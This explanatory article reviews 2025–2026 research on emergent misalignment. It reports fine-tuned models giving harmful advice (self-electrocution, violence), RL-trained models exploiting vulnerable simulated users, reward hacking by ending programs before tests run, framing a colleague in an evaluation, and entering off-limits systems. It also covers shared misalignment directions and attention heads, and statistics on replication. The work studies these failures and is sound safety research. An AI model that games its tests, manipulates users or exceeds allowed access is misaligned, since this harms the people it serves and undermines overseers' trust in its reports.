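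The order of the data mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. On one test, refusal fell by 25.2 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by 44.2 points in the copy trained on it first.

The three seeds varied only the later training, so chance variation in each copy's pretraining could have contributed to the differences. The comparison between web and safety text came out the same way on a second model, Pythia-1B, which makes this explanation less likely. The safety text may also have little effect in models that train for longer. It reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points when it made up about 1% of the earlier training, by 3.0 points at 0.1%, and by about 0.5 points when the copies started from a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens.

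## Does learned misbehaviour survive changes of model, data and training method?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data may begin to give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to that data, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers have looked for this effect in many models, with many datasets and several training methods, so it is a good test of whether a learned misbehaviour recurs when training changes.

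### From insecure code to harmful advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without mentioning the flaws. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not behave this way.

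The test questions are open-ended and unrelated to programming. In one, the user only mentions being bored. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. By the usual convention, an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues report that *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) found that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold also changed the rate substantially. Gupta and colleagues argue that much research on misalignment needs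 stronger evidence before it can support decisions about deployment or regulation.

Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a standard jailbreak test showed no strong sign of emergent misalignment, because the model gave harmful answers to harmless questions but responded to harmful requests much as before.

### The effect recurs, but its size does not

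Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using two seeds for the open models. Each copy completed 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One secure-code copy wrote that it would end the friendship, while the matching insecure-code copy described tracking the person down with a gun. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment, and they measured the effect as the secure-code copy's average score minus the insecure-code copy's.

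The effect recurred in GPT-4o, at 2.38 points. Among the open models, only two showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three more showed one with a single seed:

| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
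| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement between seeds. Llama's effect of 0.99 was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's nearly equal effect of 1.02 was. All five models moved in the same direction with both seeds. The size of the effect was much less stable, and in Llama it doubled from one seed to the other.

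When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly less aligned. But many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so part of this effect may be what the models were directly taught. Only seven of the 12 got worse on a test of truthfulness, which is less closely related to the training data.

Domingues and colleagues dealt with this problem by removing test items from the same subject area as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. If a model shows some misbehaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the score is

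Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5 because it covers half the distance to 100%. The average score across behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, between 0.079 and 0.236 for five other models, and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed, so the harmful answers caused the increases.

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its wrong answers may be due to lost knowledge. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, so the researchers' adapters could change the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Another fine-tuning method might have affected it more.

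Training these models on insecure code and testing them with only the original eight questions would have revealed almost no misbehaviour. After that training, they gave misaligned answers to the questions at an average rate of 0.00, although discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the Δ scale. The kind of misbehaviour also varied. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each combination, so they could not tell how much of this variation would appear between two runs of the same model on the same data.

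Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the effect of insecure code, while Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation. The range of sizes tested may explain the difference, because the correlation was mainly due to models with more than 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the other study had 70 billion.

### Same content, different format

The format of the training data can matter as much as its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice. A question about blood donation, for example, became a request to complete a function. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions, although the content was the same.

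Li and colleagues could also predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the model's activations on the training prompts. They then measured how far each test question's activations lay from that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers.

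In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment depends on data written by language models, which might carry hidden traits through subliminal learning. They trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted answers caused it to a lesser degree. A model trained on harmful data therefore needs to be compared with one trained on ordinary data, as well as with the original model.

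### Changing the training method

The effect survives large changes in how much fine-tuning can alter the network. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned both with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the network.

Rao and colleagues then trained the models on safe financial advice. Just 40 examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and further training on risky advice had little effect on the single-adapter version. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Testing only the first dataset might have suggested that a little safe data gives lasting protection.

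Stopping training early can prevent much of the effect. For the seven cases where insecure code had a significant effect on an open model, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a significant effect. In five cases, the model had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding skill by then. DeepSeek-V3.1 with the first seed, for instance, had learned 93% of it by step 8 of 40. A non-significant effect may still be real, so these checkpoints were not necessarily safe. With medical data, no checkpoint avoided the effect while keeping 90% of the skill.

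Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some in which the rate repeatedly rose and fell. They found no run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but behaved much better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

### A direction shared within one base model

If different harmful datasets have similar effects, they may be changing the same thing inside the model. One way to look for it is to average a model's activations over misaligned answers, average them over aligned answers, and subtract:

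v = average(h for misaligned answers) − average(h for aligned answers)

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found in a 2025 study that models fine-tuned on different datasets had very similar directions v, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and called the direction convergent.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of data:

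| Base model | Fine-tuning datasets | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
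| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The similarity is high when the datasets share a conversational format and low when one is code. Part of the difference may come from the measurement. If a model's misaligned answers also look more like code, the subtraction will capture that style along with the harm.

They also tested the direction by removing it. For a direction v of length 1, this replaces h with h − (h·v)v, so removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. A safety tool built from one dataset could therefore make a model trained on another more misaligned.

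A more detailed comparison found shared attention heads as well as a shared direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. The three models gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of a set of unrelated prompts. For each model, the researchers ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activations towards that model's misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

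Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model lowered the misalignment rate from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little or no effect. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, this recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, so the heads seem to have a similar function in all three models. These tests used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice.

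These comparisons all use fine-tuned copies of one base model, which inherit its coordinates and attention heads. The results therefore support a shared mechanism among models fine-tuned from the same base on datasets of similar format, but they are not evidence that separately pretrained models develop the same direction.

### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad medical advice but otherwise stay harmless. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues that found general misalignment much easier for a model to reach than this narrow kind, as measured by efficiency and stability.

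A model with two weights gives a possible reason. Let g be a general tendency to cause harm and m a tendency to give bad medical advice, and let the harmfulness of an answer be

a·g + b·m on medical questions, and a·g on all others

where a and b are fixed by pretraining and describe how strongly the base model responds to each weight. Fine-tuning starts with both weights at zero and raises harmfulness on medical questions to 1. Gradient descent changes g and m in proportion to a and b, so harmfulness on other questions ends at

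a² / (a² + b²)

If a and b are equal, this is 0.5, even though the data contain only medical questions. If a = 2 and b = 1, it is 0.8, and if a = 1 and b = 3, it is 0.1. The general route is easier when a is larger, because a smaller change in the weights has the same effect on the training data.

Real networks are far more complicated, but the example fits the pattern in the experiments. Misalignment spreads in every base model where a is not zero, and how much it spreads depends on pretraining. The example also explains how fine-tuned copies of one base model could share a direction that another base model lacks.

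### When the environment reverses the trend

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to misbehave if harmful answers earn a high reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 chat models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The models talked to simulated users, and the reward was the user's estimated satisfaction. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they would like answers that were bad for them. The study measured harm by how much worse a model treated these users than the others.

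| Environment | What the harmful answers do | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encourage an existing problem, such as drug use | −0.84 |
| General advice chatbot | Encourage a harmful action the user is considering | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Echo the user's political views | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the first environment and more harmful in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice environment step by step. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between size and harm. When they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed the clues in those users' writing style, the correlation came close to that of the therapy environment. Larger models seem better at following a clear cue to be careful, but also at detecting and exploiting a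 subtle hint about what a user wants to hear.

Safety training probably provided the protection in the therapy environment. Two models with about 7 billion weights and no chat or safety training became much more harmful there than their chat versions. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that training can only reinforce answers a model already produces. In their set-up, the model wrote five answers to each prompt. If 1% of its answers are harmful, about 5% of these sets contain at least one harmful answer, but if 20% are harmful, 67% of the sets do. The relation between model size and harm reverses between environments, but the comparison with versions that lacked chat and safety training does not establish that safety training itself makes models worse in the other two environments.

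When models from several companies misbehave in similar ways during testing, for example by entering computer systems that were meant to be off limits, the models may have developed a common tendency, or the companies may have built tests that reward the same shortcut. Running each company's model in the others' tests would help distinguish these explanations. If the misbehaviour depended on the test rather than the model, it would be weak evidence of a common tendency.

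### How many runs count as evidence

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied emergent misalignment from reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. They gave Llama-3.3-70B coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, such as by ending the program before the tests ran. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned in other situations, including an evaluation where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

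Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, although an earlier replication by other researchers had found no measurable benefit from such prompts. Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same idea in advance by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 in four runs) than in runs without the documents (0.25 to 0.36 in five runs).

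They tested this difference by treating each run as one observation. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine. If the documents made no difference, each set of four would be equally likely to be the group that received them, and only one set contains the four highest scores. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest possible when comparing four runs with five. With three runs in each group, there are only 20 possible choices. A two-sided test counts both the most extreme choice and its mirror image, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.1, however large the effect is.

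Sampling more answers from each run does not solve this. Suppose two runs give misaligned answers 10% and 40% of the time, and a researcher collects 1,000 answers from each. Pooling all 2,000 gives a rate of 25% with a standard error of about one percentage point. Treating each run as one observation gives the same average but a standard error of 15 points. The smaller standard error applies only to these two networks, so a researcher predicting the rate for a third needs the larger one.

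A property that appears in all of a few training runs may still be absent from many others. If it appears in a share q of all possible runs, the chance of seeing it in three runs out of three is q³, which is above 5% unless q is below 0.37. Three out of three is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with the property being absent from up to 63% of runs. With ten out of ten the limit is 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 runs that all show the property.

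These calculations also apply only to the kind of run the researchers repeated. All nine of Jose and Stastny's runs started from the same Llama model, or from one copy of it trained on the documents, so they don't measure how much the result varies between base models or sets of documents. Measuring that variation would require several fine-tuning runs on each of several separately pretrained models, like those Chang and colleagues used for refusals.
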